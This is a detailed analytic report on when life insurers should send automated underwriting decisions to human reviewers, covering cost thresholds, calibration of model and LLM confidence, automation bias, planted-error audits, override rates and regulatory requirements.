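The loss L depends heavily on the size of the policy. Suppose L is $8,000 for a $500,000 policy and grows in proportion to the amount of cover. If reviewers find 60% of errors and f is zero, the referral threshold is 0.8% for a $2 million policy and 12.5% for a $125,000 policy. This is a good argument for using policy size as a trigger, though a single cutoff, such as $1 million, is a crude way to do so.

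Small errors rarely justify a review. The misclassification that Hu and Kocisak priced at $69 wouldn't be worth a $150 review even if the insurer knew it had happened. Most of the benefit comes from finding rare, serious errors. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus*, missed declines and postponements made up 1.8% of accelerated policies but caused 40% of the slippage.

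The cost c depends on how thorough the review is. Innes and Dalton, in *EHR Retro Study*, assume that an underwriter's time costs $38 for a light review and $75 for a full one, and that laboratory tests and a doctor's statement add $175. A light review can be worthwhile at a lower risk than full underwriting, even if it misses more errors. Suppose the $38 review finds 30% of severe errors and full underwriting, at $250, finds 90%. With L = $8,000 and f = 0, the light review pays for itself when the risk is above 1.6%. Full underwriting is better above about 4.4%, because the additional errors it finds then justify the extra $212.

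An insurer can also buy more data before deciding how much work to give an underwriter. Innes and Dalton had underwriting consultants assess 144 old applications in two simulated programmes. With the usual data, the consultants could decide 66% of cases without laboratory tests or a doctor's statement. When they started with electronic health records, which cost about $50 per policy, this rose to 86%. In 2% of cases, the records raised a new doubt that prevented a decision. These results are probably optimistic for a typical insurer, since the study included only applicants with available records. Innes and Dalton also work for Munich Re, whose partner MIB sells such records.

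Follow-up questions are cheaper still. Suppose the automated decisions for 100 applicants with asthma each have a 4% risk of being a severe error. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors, reviewing all 100 decisions costs $15,000 and finds 2.4 errors on average. Suppose a few extra questions then separate 80 applicants with a 1% risk from 20 with a 16% risk. Reviewing only the 20 costs $3,000 and finds 1.9 errors on average, or 80% as many for a fifth of the cost. This works only if applicants answer honestly.

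The cost of delay is the hardest figure to estimate. In Gen Re's survey, insurers placed 86% of the applications they approved through an automated route, but only 63% of those they approved after full underwriting. Suppose a sound policy is worth $500 to the insurer. If the slower process caused the whole 23-point gap, f would be $115, and the threshold at a 60% detection rate would rise from 3.1% to 5.4%.

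The true effect is probably smaller, because full underwriting handles more people with health problems, who may reject the price they are offered. Among the insurers in Munich Re's survey, those with the highest acceleration rates even had the lowest placement rates, apparently in part because direct sales to consumers combine fast decisions with many abandoned purchases. An insurer could measure f better by comparing its random holdouts with similar applicants who got an immediate offer.

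Low cost, a good customer experience and protection against slippage are conflicting goals, but an insurer doesn't have to pick one. The cost rule puts all three in dollars, as c, f and L, so the insurer can see how much of one it gives up for another. Erin McClintock of Nationwide Financial instead advised insurers to concentrate on one goal and said some loss on the other two is inevitable, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *LIMRA panelists suggest best practices for accelerated underwriting*.

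### When underwriters run out of time

The rule so far assumes that an underwriter is available whenever a review is worthwhile. At 45 minutes a case, the example insurer's 16,000 referrals need 12,000 hours a year, or eight underwriters who each spend 1,500 hours on files. With exactly eight, the insurer could not clear the backlog from a busy week during an average week, because new referrals would fill everyone's time. Hiring more may be difficult, since some respondents to Munich Re's survey expected the supply of underwriters to shrink.

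When the queue is full, the insurer should rank cases by expected benefit per hour of review. The table shows four invented applications, again assuming a 60% detection rate and f = 0.

| Application | Risk of severe error | Loss avoided | Expected benefit | Review time | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million policy | 2% | $32,000 | $384 | 45 minutes | $512 |
| $500,000 policy | 5% | $8,000 | $240 | 45 minutes | $320 |
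| $1 million policy, long medical record | 4% | $16,000 | $384 | 90 minutes | $256 |
| $125,000 policy | 15% | $2,000 | $180 | 45 minutes | $240 |

The riskiest application comes last because its policy is small. The $1 million application has the same expected benefit as the $2 million one but takes twice as long to review, so it comes third. At $150 for 45 minutes, an hour of review costs $200, so all four are worth reviewing if time allows. If the underwriters only have time for cases worth at least $300 an hour, the insurer has in effect raised the threshold for a $500,000 policy from 3.1% to 4.7%.

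The insurer also has to decide what to do with applications that aren't on the review list. It could accept some without review and bear the expected loss, but not those without a valid engine decision, such as an application with a mismatched prescription history. For those, the insurer has to make the applicant wait or ask for more information.

Without a ranking, a backlog tends to shorten reviews. Suppose a manager loosens the referral criteria and referrals rise to 20,000 a year. The same eight underwriters can keep up only by cutting each review from 45 minutes to 36. If they keep reviews at 45 minutes, the queue grows by about 330 cases a month, and after three months a new applicant would wait about three extra weeks.

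Referring more applications could reduce the number of errors caught if underwriters have to rush their reviews. Suppose 5% of the original 16,000 cases contain a severe error and underwriters find 60% of these 800 errors, or 480. Adding 4,000 cases with a 3.5% error rate brings the total to 940 errors. If shorter reviews reduce the detection rate to 45%, underwriters find only about 420, fewer than before despite reviewing a quarter more applications. These figures are invented, and the outcome depends on how much accuracy suffers under time pressure, but an insurer should check its staffing before it adds a referral trigger.

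### Why the probabilities have to be right

The cost rule depends on p being calibrated, which means that about 3% of the cases with an estimated risk of 3% are severe errors. Suppose the engine estimates a 2% risk for a group whose true risk is 5%. With a threshold of 3.1%, it accepts them all, and the insurer loses an average of $90 per case by not reviewing them (0.05 × 0.6 × $8,000 − $150). If the engine instead estimates 4% for a group whose true risk is 1%, the insurer loses an average of $102 on each review.

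*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case is on. If the threshold is 3.1%, the insurer should refer an application whether the applicant's risk is 10% or 20%, so mistaking one for the other does no harm. But the exact figure matters once the queue is full and the insurer has to rank cases.

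*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals to decide if the estimated probabilities are wrong, and recommends separate thresholds for different classes of case. For instance, an engine that underestimates risk only for people over 60 could use a lower threshold for them. Correcting the estimate would be better, but that requires enough data.

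An insurer can check calibration by grouping audited cases by estimated risk and counting the errors in each group, but the groups quickly become small. If auditors find nine severe errors in 300 cases with an estimated risk of 3%, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The observed rate matches the estimate, but the insurer still can't tell whether these applicants belong above or below a threshold of 3.1%. Results from referred cases help because underwriters review all of them, though the insurer has to allow for errors the underwriters miss. An insurer probably can't justify more than a few risk bands.

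### Can a language model report its own uncertainty?

An insurer that uses a language model to read medical files might ask it how likely its answer is to be wrong, and use the reply as p. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) explains that this is risky because a model trained on text learns how people express confidence rather than how often its own answers are right.

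Recent tests show that a model's stated confidence contains useful information but is often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. An insurer that relied on stated confidence to decide referrals would therefore refer too few difficult cases and too many simple ones.

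One of the six tests is close to life insurance. The models were given a person's sex and current minimum age, and had to guess the age at which the person would die and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Over the whole test, models designed to reason step by step were much better at judging their own accuracy, with average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%. Ordinary chat models had average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%.

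ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Somebody who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

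Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from Google's previous generation. An insurer therefore can't assume an update will improve calibration, especially if it switches to a smaller, cheaper model. The results are only weak evidence that accuracy and calibration conflict. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, but the two leading models' Brier scores are identical to three decimal places.

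Neither study tested underwriting decisions, and suppliers have since released newer models. The safest approach is to treat a model's stated confidence as a raw score and calibrate it with the insurer's own audits. If auditors find errors in 8% of the files with a stated confidence of 95%, the insurer should assume an error rate of 8% for such files, rather than 5%. It should repeat the calibration after each model update.

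Calibration can't help if the model gives almost every file the same score. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked only to state their confidence as a percentage report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The insurer could use audits to learn the average error rate of those files, but it still couldn't choose which ones to send to an underwriter.

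### Learning where people do better

So far, d has been the same for every case, but underwriters are better at finding some errors than others. Learning-to-defer methods use past decisions to estimate where underwriters outperform the model, and send those cases to them.

Suppose an engine makes the right decision for 80% of applicants with a history of depression, while underwriters do so for 75%. For applicants with heart murmurs, the engine is right 90% of the time and underwriters 98%. A rule based only on the engine's uncertainty would refer the depression cases first and make those decisions slightly worse. Learning to defer would refer the heart murmur cases, because underwriters are more accurate than the engine on them.

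*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces learning to defer to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who trained a model and its referral rule together and accounted for human mistakes. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed that minimising the 2018 paper's training formula doesn't reliably produce the best referral rule, and proposed a formula that does. Their method ignores the model's mistakes on cases that go to people, so the model can specialise in the cases it keeps.

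This specialisation is risky if people are sometimes unavailable. If half of an insurer's underwriters are ill, the engine may have to decide cases it never learned to handle. Alves and colleagues therefore train the model on all cases and estimate people's accuracy separately.

In their method, one model estimates the correct decision and another estimates the chance that each expert would get a particular case right. The second model learns from past cases that need only one expert's opinion each. Earlier methods for teams required every expert's opinion on every training case, which would be very expensive for an insurer. A program then assigns the whole batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of errors, without giving anyone more work than they can handle.

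Assigning several cases together can catch many more errors than sending each one to the best available underwriter as it arrives. Suppose Ana finds 90% of errors in diabetes cases and 80% in heart cases, while Ben finds 40% and 75%. Each has time for one more case. If a heart case arrives first and goes to Ana, Ben gets the diabetes case, and their detection rates average 60%. If the insurer waits and assigns both together, Ana gets the diabetes case, Ben gets the heart case, and the average is 82.5%.

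Alves and colleagues tested their method on simulated fraud alerts and reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. All nine fraud analysts were synthetic, because few large public datasets include decisions from several experts. Real underwriters may be less consistent, and their accuracy may change with training or fatigue.

Life insurers would also struggle to collect the data. To learn where underwriters do better, an insurer must know the right answer in cases the underwriters have decided, which usually requires fuller evidence or a second opinion. The example insurer's random audits find far too few severe errors to estimate each underwriter's skill for each illness. The insurer could start by estimating d for a few broad types of error, such as hidden smoking, misread records and undisclosed disease.

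### Decisions that hurt the applicant

A serious objection to cost rules is that they ignore harm to applicants. If the engine wrongly declines a healthy parent, the insurer loses the profit on one policy, but the family may be left without $500,000 of cover. Suppose the lost profit is $500, a review costs $150, and reviewers find 60% of wrongful declines. Under a cost rule, the insurer would review a decline only if it had at least a 50% chance of being wrong.

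Higher prices can do harm too. Salangsang, in *Declined by a machine?*, describes an applicant who gave no blood sample and was quickly offered, without explanation, "Table 2", a price grade for people with above-average risk. The engine may have inferred an illness from her prescriptions. An underwriter could ask why she was taking them. For example, doctors prescribe some blood-pressure drugs to prevent migraines.

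The insurer could include the applicant's harm in L. If the total loss from a wrongful decline is $10,000 instead of $500, the threshold falls from 50% to 2.5%. Delay also matters less here, since an applicant who would otherwise be refused loses little by waiting. But somebody has to set the loss figure, and an insurer has an incentive to set it low.

Policy size is also a poor guide to which adverse decisions a human should review. Ranking applications by the insurer's possible loss puts small policies last, and the people who buy them may be the least able to cope without cover. For adverse decisions, the insurer could instead set a separate, lower escalation threshold that doesn't depend on policy size.

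A separate threshold still requires an estimate of how often the engine's adverse decisions are wrong. Insurers rarely have such an estimate, because their audits mostly cover accepted applicants. Compulsory review does not require it, since a person checks every adverse decision. The reviews also produce the data for it if the insurer records how often underwriters change the decision and why.

The example insurer already has underwriters decide every application that its engine doesn't accept. Suppose it also wants them to review 3,000 applicants a year whom the engine accepts at a higher-than-standard price. At 45 minutes each, these reviews would take 2,250 hours a year, the work of one and a half underwriters. Without extra staff, they would displace 3,000 other reviews, some of which might have found severe errors.

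Where the law leaves the choice to the insurer, a reasonable compromise is to require human review of declines and large price increases, and to use a lower threshold for small increases. The underwriter must be able to ask for more evidence and override the engine, or the applicant will wait longer for the same answer.

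## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Insurers have published very little on how often underwriters catch an engine's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from lending, medicine and laboratory experiments, and it suggests that reviewers miss many errors unless they have information the software lacks.

The closest insurance evidence is a small survey of 46 underwriters who insure businesses against liability claims, reported in *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters* (Larzelere, 2021). Of the 28 who worked with predictive models, 24 had at some point used a model's result despite disagreeing with it, and 16 of those 24 said this frustrated them. All but one of the 28 had authority to override the model, though 17 had it only sometimes. Some underwriters spent less time on a case because they expected the model's result to prevail.

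Larzelere recruited the underwriters from his own contacts for a master's thesis, and we can't tell from the survey whether they or the models were right. But it does show that closer attention wouldn't stop every error, because a reviewer may notice one and still let it through when the guidelines require it or an appeal takes too long.

A study of workers' compensation in Chile is more encouraging. Physicians there decide whether a medical visit is work-related, in which case the insurance covers it fully. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022) used the gradual introduction of a computer system to study how alerting physicians to its recommendation affected their decisions. They found that the alerts improved them. However, these decisions were about claims rather than underwriting, and the software was helping the physicians, whereas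 an underwriter who audits an engine is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

### How much underwriters disagree with each other

We need to know the right answer before we can say that a reviewer caught an error. Insurers usually treat an experienced underwriter's decision as the right answer, but another underwriter might have decided differently.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tested this at a large insurance company and described the result with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein in their book *Noise* (2021). In 2015, 48 underwriters priced the same set of cases, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'*. The underwriters insured financial firms against fraud, and the cases were realistic and fairly routine for them, Kahneman says in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019).

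Kahneman called this exercise a noise audit. He measured noise by picking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two premiums. If one charges $9,500 and the other $16,700, the difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, which gives 55%. The median difference for the whole group was also 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Kahneman told Contagious that the company's executives had expected about 10%. The claims adjusters were nearly as inconsistent as the underwriters, with a median difference of 43%.

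*So, You Think You Can Underwrite?* by Pui and Feddersen reports an even larger gap. The underwriters in the study expected a typical colleague's price to differ from their own by 27%, but the actual difference was 79%. Feddersen works for Swiss Re, and the article doesn't say how many underwriters took part. It is mainly about large commercial risks such as natural catastrophes, which are unusually hard to price.

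Life underwriters probably disagree much less than Kahneman's specialists, who could name any premium, because they follow a detailed manual and choose from a handful of risk classes. Some disagreement is still likely, and it can make an engine look worse than it is. If an auditor picks the right class in 92% of files, even a perfect engine will seem to be wrong in the other 8%. Some of the disagreements in Munich Re's audits could be the auditors' mistakes.

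An insurer can estimate how often underwriters disagree on identical evidence by giving 200 audited files to a second underwriter without showing her the first one's decision. If the two choose different risk classes in 20 files, the estimated disagreement rate is about 10%. Disagreement probably affects severe errors less, because two underwriters are more likely to disagree about borderline cholesterol than about untreated cancer.

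### What happened when lenders compared people with software

Lenders have run larger experiments than insurers, partly because they learn within a few years which borrowers failed to repay.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large American car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the software or to a human underwriter. About two million applications from 4,000 car dealerships led to 140,000 loans. The human-underwritten loans earned a profit of 26.4%. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more (about 10%) and had a default rate 1.6 points lower (about 7%). The software also charged interest rates 0.44 points higher, so better detection of bad borrowers can't explain all of the extra profit.

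The published version of *Rise of the Machines* found that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and that the software's advantage came mostly from riskier and more complex ones. This weakens the case for the common practice of sending difficult cases to people, since a person may not do better on the cases that are difficult for software.

Incentives explain part of the gap. The lender had stricter rules for loans above 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters who wanted to win business could compete hard for risky borrowers just below that limit. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was eight percentage points lower for the software's loans than for the human-underwritten ones. Life underwriters may feel similar pressure when a sales agent is waiting for an approval.

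The experiment compared people with software that replaced them, so it doesn't show how well people review software. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came closer by testing what happens when people can adjust a machine's recommendation. It studied 428 businesses that sell goods on credit and use a model to decide how much credit each customer should get. A random half received a slider that let them raise or lower the model's recommended credit line, with instructions to use it if they had private information about a customer.

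Businesses that had the slider departed further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers. But the reduction in credit risk came only from private customers with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other customers, human adjustments made no detectable difference. Where several businesses competed for the same customer, the adjustments increased credit risk but also increased sales.

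The experiment ran for only about three months after the slider appeared, and Costello sits on an advisory board of the company that supplied the model. The result is still plausible, because people helped most where the model had the least information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in small-business loans. Loan officers added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when they used more soft information (facts that are hard to reduce to numbers), and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

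This general lesson probably applies to insurers, but the numbers may not. A trade creditor may have dealt with a customer for years, whereas a life underwriter usually sees only the applicant's file. If that file contains the same prescription history that the engine has already processed, the underwriter has much less to add.

### More scrutiny or more evidence

An insurer can try to improve its reviews by having people read more carefully or by giving them more information about each applicant. Suppose again that 300 of the example insurer's 480 severe errors a year involve illnesses that appear in none of the databases the engine searched, so only 180 are visible in the file. An underwriter who reads every accepted file and recognises 80% of the visible errors will find 144. Reading more carefully could raise that to 180 at most.

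If the insurer obtains medical records for half of the applicants and they reveal 150 of the 300 hidden illnesses, the same underwriter will find 264 errors, still overlooking one visible error in five. The records help her catch 120 more errors, whereas perfect attention without them would add 36.

Munich Re had underwriters assess over 800 old applications from several insurers with varying amounts of evidence, and recorded how their decisions changed when they also saw electronic health records. In 4% of cases, the records changed an accelerated offer to a decline. In another 8%, they led to a referral to an underwriter. The records also raised the share of cases that could be decided quickly from 68% to 79%.

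Munich Re sells related services, so it has an interest in the result. The study also relied on underwriters' judgements rather than data on deaths. RGA's *The danger of keeping it too simple with digital underwriting evidence* raises the same problem about a similar test, in which underwriters declined 13 of 156 previously accepted cases after considering health records. The usual calculation assumes that those 13 people will die at the same rate as people insurers declined in the past, and that rate may be too high. The sample is also small, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 14% for the share declined.

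Noise could also explain some of the changes, because underwriters who read the same file twice might change their minds. But noise should push decisions in both directions. In *Leading with EHRs*, Innes and Dalton compared 92 applications that underwriters could decide both with and without health records. The records led to a more cautious decision in 12% of them and a less cautious one in 1%, or about 11 cases against one. If both directions were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

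The main practical limit is that many records never arrive. Innes and Dalton report that 53% of MIB's searches nationwide succeeded in early 2026, so an insurer that relies on health records still needs a plan for the roughly half of applicants whose records are missing.

A more controlled comparison comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists different combinations of AI predictions and background information about the patient. The AI predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the background information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what was already visible to them in the X-ray.

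### Why people follow a wrong recommendation

Other reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An underwriter may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group lost almost half of its accuracy.

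Underwriters' tendency to accept the software's decisions is partly a sensible response to its accuracy. If an engine is right in 98% of cases, an underwriter who accepts every decision will be right just as often, while a careful colleague will read about 50 files to find one error. Managers who reward speed will prefer the first underwriter until claims reveal the missed errors.

Better software can lead to worse decisions. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. An insurer that improves its underwriting software should retest its reviewers, because they may have started to check less.

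*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

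This result weakens the assumption that adding a person can only make a decision safer, but it doesn't mean that insurers should stop reviewing decisions. The experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and an insurer may reasonably accept a few more small mistakes to catch a $2 million policy for someone with advanced heart disease. Insurers also can't always know in advance whether people or software will be better.

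Discrimination is especially hard for individual reviewers to detect. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

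The participants' own prejudices also affected their choices, even when the AI was fair. An insurer that compares outcomes across groups should therefore do so both before and after human review.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task designed to resemble baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who find nothing for a long time tend to give up on each search sooner.

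In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) reported the same effect in real medical work. They slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

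Some of these misses may be slips rather than failures to see. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Many participants had apparently responded too fast and realised it a moment later. In later experiments, correction helped less with some other kinds of target, but letting underwriters reopen a file they have just approved still costs an insurer little.

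Reading a medical file is different from searching an image, and nobody knows how large the effect is in underwriting. If it were as large as in the mammography study, it would matter a good deal. The example insurer's random audit contains about 24 severe errors among 1,200 files, or one in 50. Auditors would overlook about three of them at a 12% miss rate and about seven at 30%.

The effect also favors targeted audits. If an insurer selects suspicious files and 10% of them contain a severe error, underwriters will find errors more often and may stay more alert. The detection rate would then be higher than a random audit would achieve.

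### When a signature replaces a review

The American health insurer Cigna reportedly gave only nominal human review to some claims, which are requests to pay for treatment a patient has already received. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), writing for the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis. When claims didn't match the list, a company doctor could sign off the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

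According to internal documents that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours.

Cigna disputed this account. It said the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests and used simple code matching rather than artificial intelligence. It also said no patient was denied care, since the review took place after treatment. But patients could still receive a bill.

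Cigna's explanation partly justifies the software, since a fixed rule may match codes well and an insurer may not need a doctor to repeat the comparison. But a doctor can't notice in 1.2 seconds that a patient had an unusual reason for a test, so the doctor's signature adds nothing and the insurer shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

A life insurer could unintentionally end up in a similar position. If it asks one underwriter to approve 400 adverse decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough time to confirm that the engine applied its rule correctly, but not to read a medical history and decide whether the rule made sense. Review times are easy to record, so the insurer can at least find out whether this is happening.

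### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to measure reviewers is to give them files with known errors and count how many they find. An insurer might take an old application in which a doctor's report revealed severe kidney disease, restore the engine's original mistaken offer, and place the file in an underwriter's normal queue. The file must include the evidence of the disease, because otherwise the insurer would be faulting the underwriter for missing something she couldn't have seen.

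Suppose the example insurer plants 50 errors and its auditors find 35. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. This uncertainty carries over into the estimate of the engine's own error rate. If the auditors find severe errors in 1.4% of real files, the true rate is 2% at a detection rate of 70%, about 1.7% at 81%, and 2.5% at 56%. The estimate therefore ranges from roughly 415 to 600 severe errors a year, even before allowing for chance in the audit sample.

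Fifty planted errors are too few to compare different kinds of mistake. If the insurer divides them equally among five kinds and the auditors find seven of the ten misread diagnoses, the confidence interval for the detection rate of that kind runs from about 40% to 89%. The insurer would do better to test only the one or two kinds that cause the largest losses.

Planted errors may also make auditors search more carefully, because they find errors more often. If the insurer adds 50 of them to a year's 1,200 audits, the number of files with severe errors rises from 24 to 74, or from 2% to about 6% of the total. The measured detection rate could therefore be higher than the normal one, though the extra care is an advantage for an insurer that mainly wants better reviews. Airport security software regularly inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images, partly to keep staff alert.

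In laboratory searches, Wolfe and his colleagues later found that people were better at detecting rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer. An underwriting department could try a similar short practice session on old files. Because this evidence comes from visual search, the insurer should check whether the practice works by comparing underwriters who had it with others who didn't.

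The insurer has to make sure that a planted file never becomes a real policy or triggers a request to a real doctor. It should also tell staff that it runs such tests, though not which files are planted, or they may reasonably feel tricked.

### Second reviews and first impressions

In a blind second review, another underwriter assesses the file without seeing what the engine or the first underwriter decided. Ordinary referrals rarely work like this. Pui and Feddersen describe a common process in which a model produces a price, an underwriter adjusts it, and a more senior underwriter approves the result. The senior underwriter sees the case as the first underwriter framed it, and may look mainly for information that supports the proposed price.

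A second underwriter, like a second AI model, adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the first. If each finds 60% of the visible severe errors, together they miss 16% when their mistakes are unrelated, but 40% when the second always agrees with the first.

Blind reviews also let an insurer estimate how many errors both underwriters missed. Suppose the first underwriter finds 14 severe errors and the second finds 12, including eight of the first one's 14, or 57%. If the second underwriter found the same share of all severe errors, the total is 12 ÷ 0.57, or about 21. Together the two found 18 different errors, so both missed about three. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low when both underwriters tend to miss the same difficult cases.

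When underwriters set a price, averaging two independent judgements reduces the random part of their disagreement by about 29%. It does not correct mistakes that both underwriters make, such as relying on an outdated manual. A second review of every file would double the cost, so most insurers could afford it only for a sample or for their largest policies.

A cheaper measure is to have the underwriter record a decision before she sees the engine's. The insurer can then tell whether she spotted a problem herself, and whether seeing the engine's decision improved or worsened hers. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. These methods reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations alone did. Participants disliked the methods that worked best, which could make those methods hard to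 sustain in a busy department.

However, an underwriter's first judgement may not stay independent of the engine. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which people made a prediction, saw an algorithm's risk assessment, and could then revise their answer. Those who saw the assessment every time gradually learned to imitate the algorithm in their first predictions. An underwriter who has seen thousands of the engine's decisions may likewise reproduce its mistakes before seeing its decision on a new case.

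Showing advice selectively may help. In the same experiment, people made more accurate predictions and paid more attention to the advice when they received it only in cases where the algorithm was likely to be better than their first answer. An insurer could hide the engine's decision in some cases to check whether its underwriters still make their own judgements.

Changing reviewers' instructions may sometimes help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. Lenders and life insurers differ in many ways, but this is one of the few remedies tested on people doing their real jobs. It is also inexpensive to try, provided that managers don't penalise underwriters for slowing down.

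The case for limits on workload rests more on common sense than on experiments. A cap of ten files a day would give an underwriter 45 minutes for each and keep a backlog from shortening her reviews, but it can't ensure that she uses the time well. The insurer could plant the same errors in the queues of underwriters with different workloads and see at what workload they start to miss more of them.

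### Why an override rate can't show whether review works

Many companies track how often reviewers override the software because the figure is easy to collect. But the override rate depends on the quality of both the software and the reviewers, and it includes both good and bad overrides without separating them.

Suppose three teams each review 1,000 decisions, of which the engine got 50 wrong.

| Team | Engine errors corrected | Sound decisions wrongly changed | Override rate | Errors after review |
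|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 5% | 20 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 5% | 90 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |

Teams A and B have the same override rate, but A removes more than half of the errors while B nearly doubles them. Team C reviews nothing and still leaves fewer errors than B. A manager who set a target for the override rate could easily turn a team like C into one like B, since the simplest way to raise the rate is to change borderline cases at random.

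A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the engine may have improved, the underwriters may have stopped checking, or the company may have made overrides harder to get approved. Larzelere's survey suggests the last possibility is realistic, since most of the underwriters who used a model had followed results they disagreed with. In the European experiment, people followed the fair and the discriminatory system equally often, so the override rate would not have revealed the discrimination.

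To learn more, an insurer has to check whether the overrides were right. It could get fuller evidence on all 50 of Team A's overrides and ask an auditor to decide those cases without knowing who chose which answer. About 40 would be justified, compared with five for Team B.

Team C has no overrides to check, so the insurer also needs a random sample of the decisions that reviewers left alone. Of the 950 decisions that Team A didn't change, about 1% are wrong, compared with nearly 5% for Team B and 5% for Team C. In a sample of 200 unchanged decisions from each team, an auditor would expect to find about two errors for A, nine for B and ten for C. Chance could easily hide the difference between B and C, so the insurer has to check B's overrides as well to see it clearly.

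## What do regulators require of human oversight?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom generally let insurers automate underwriting without having a person review every decision. They also let each insurer choose how many decisions to audit. The rules differ mainly in what a rejected applicant can demand and in how much evidence the insurer must keep to show that its controls work.

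Laws, guidance and examination questions differ in legal force. An insurer that breaks a binding law can face penalties. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets existing law. Examination questions have the least force because they only help officials inspect a company, though a poor answer may lead to a closer inspection.

| Rule | Legal force | Must a person review every decision? | Is a sample audit enough? |
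|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Guidance on existing state law | No | Depends on the risk |
| NAIC AI Risk Evaluation Supplement | Examination questions | No | Depends on the evidence that controls work |
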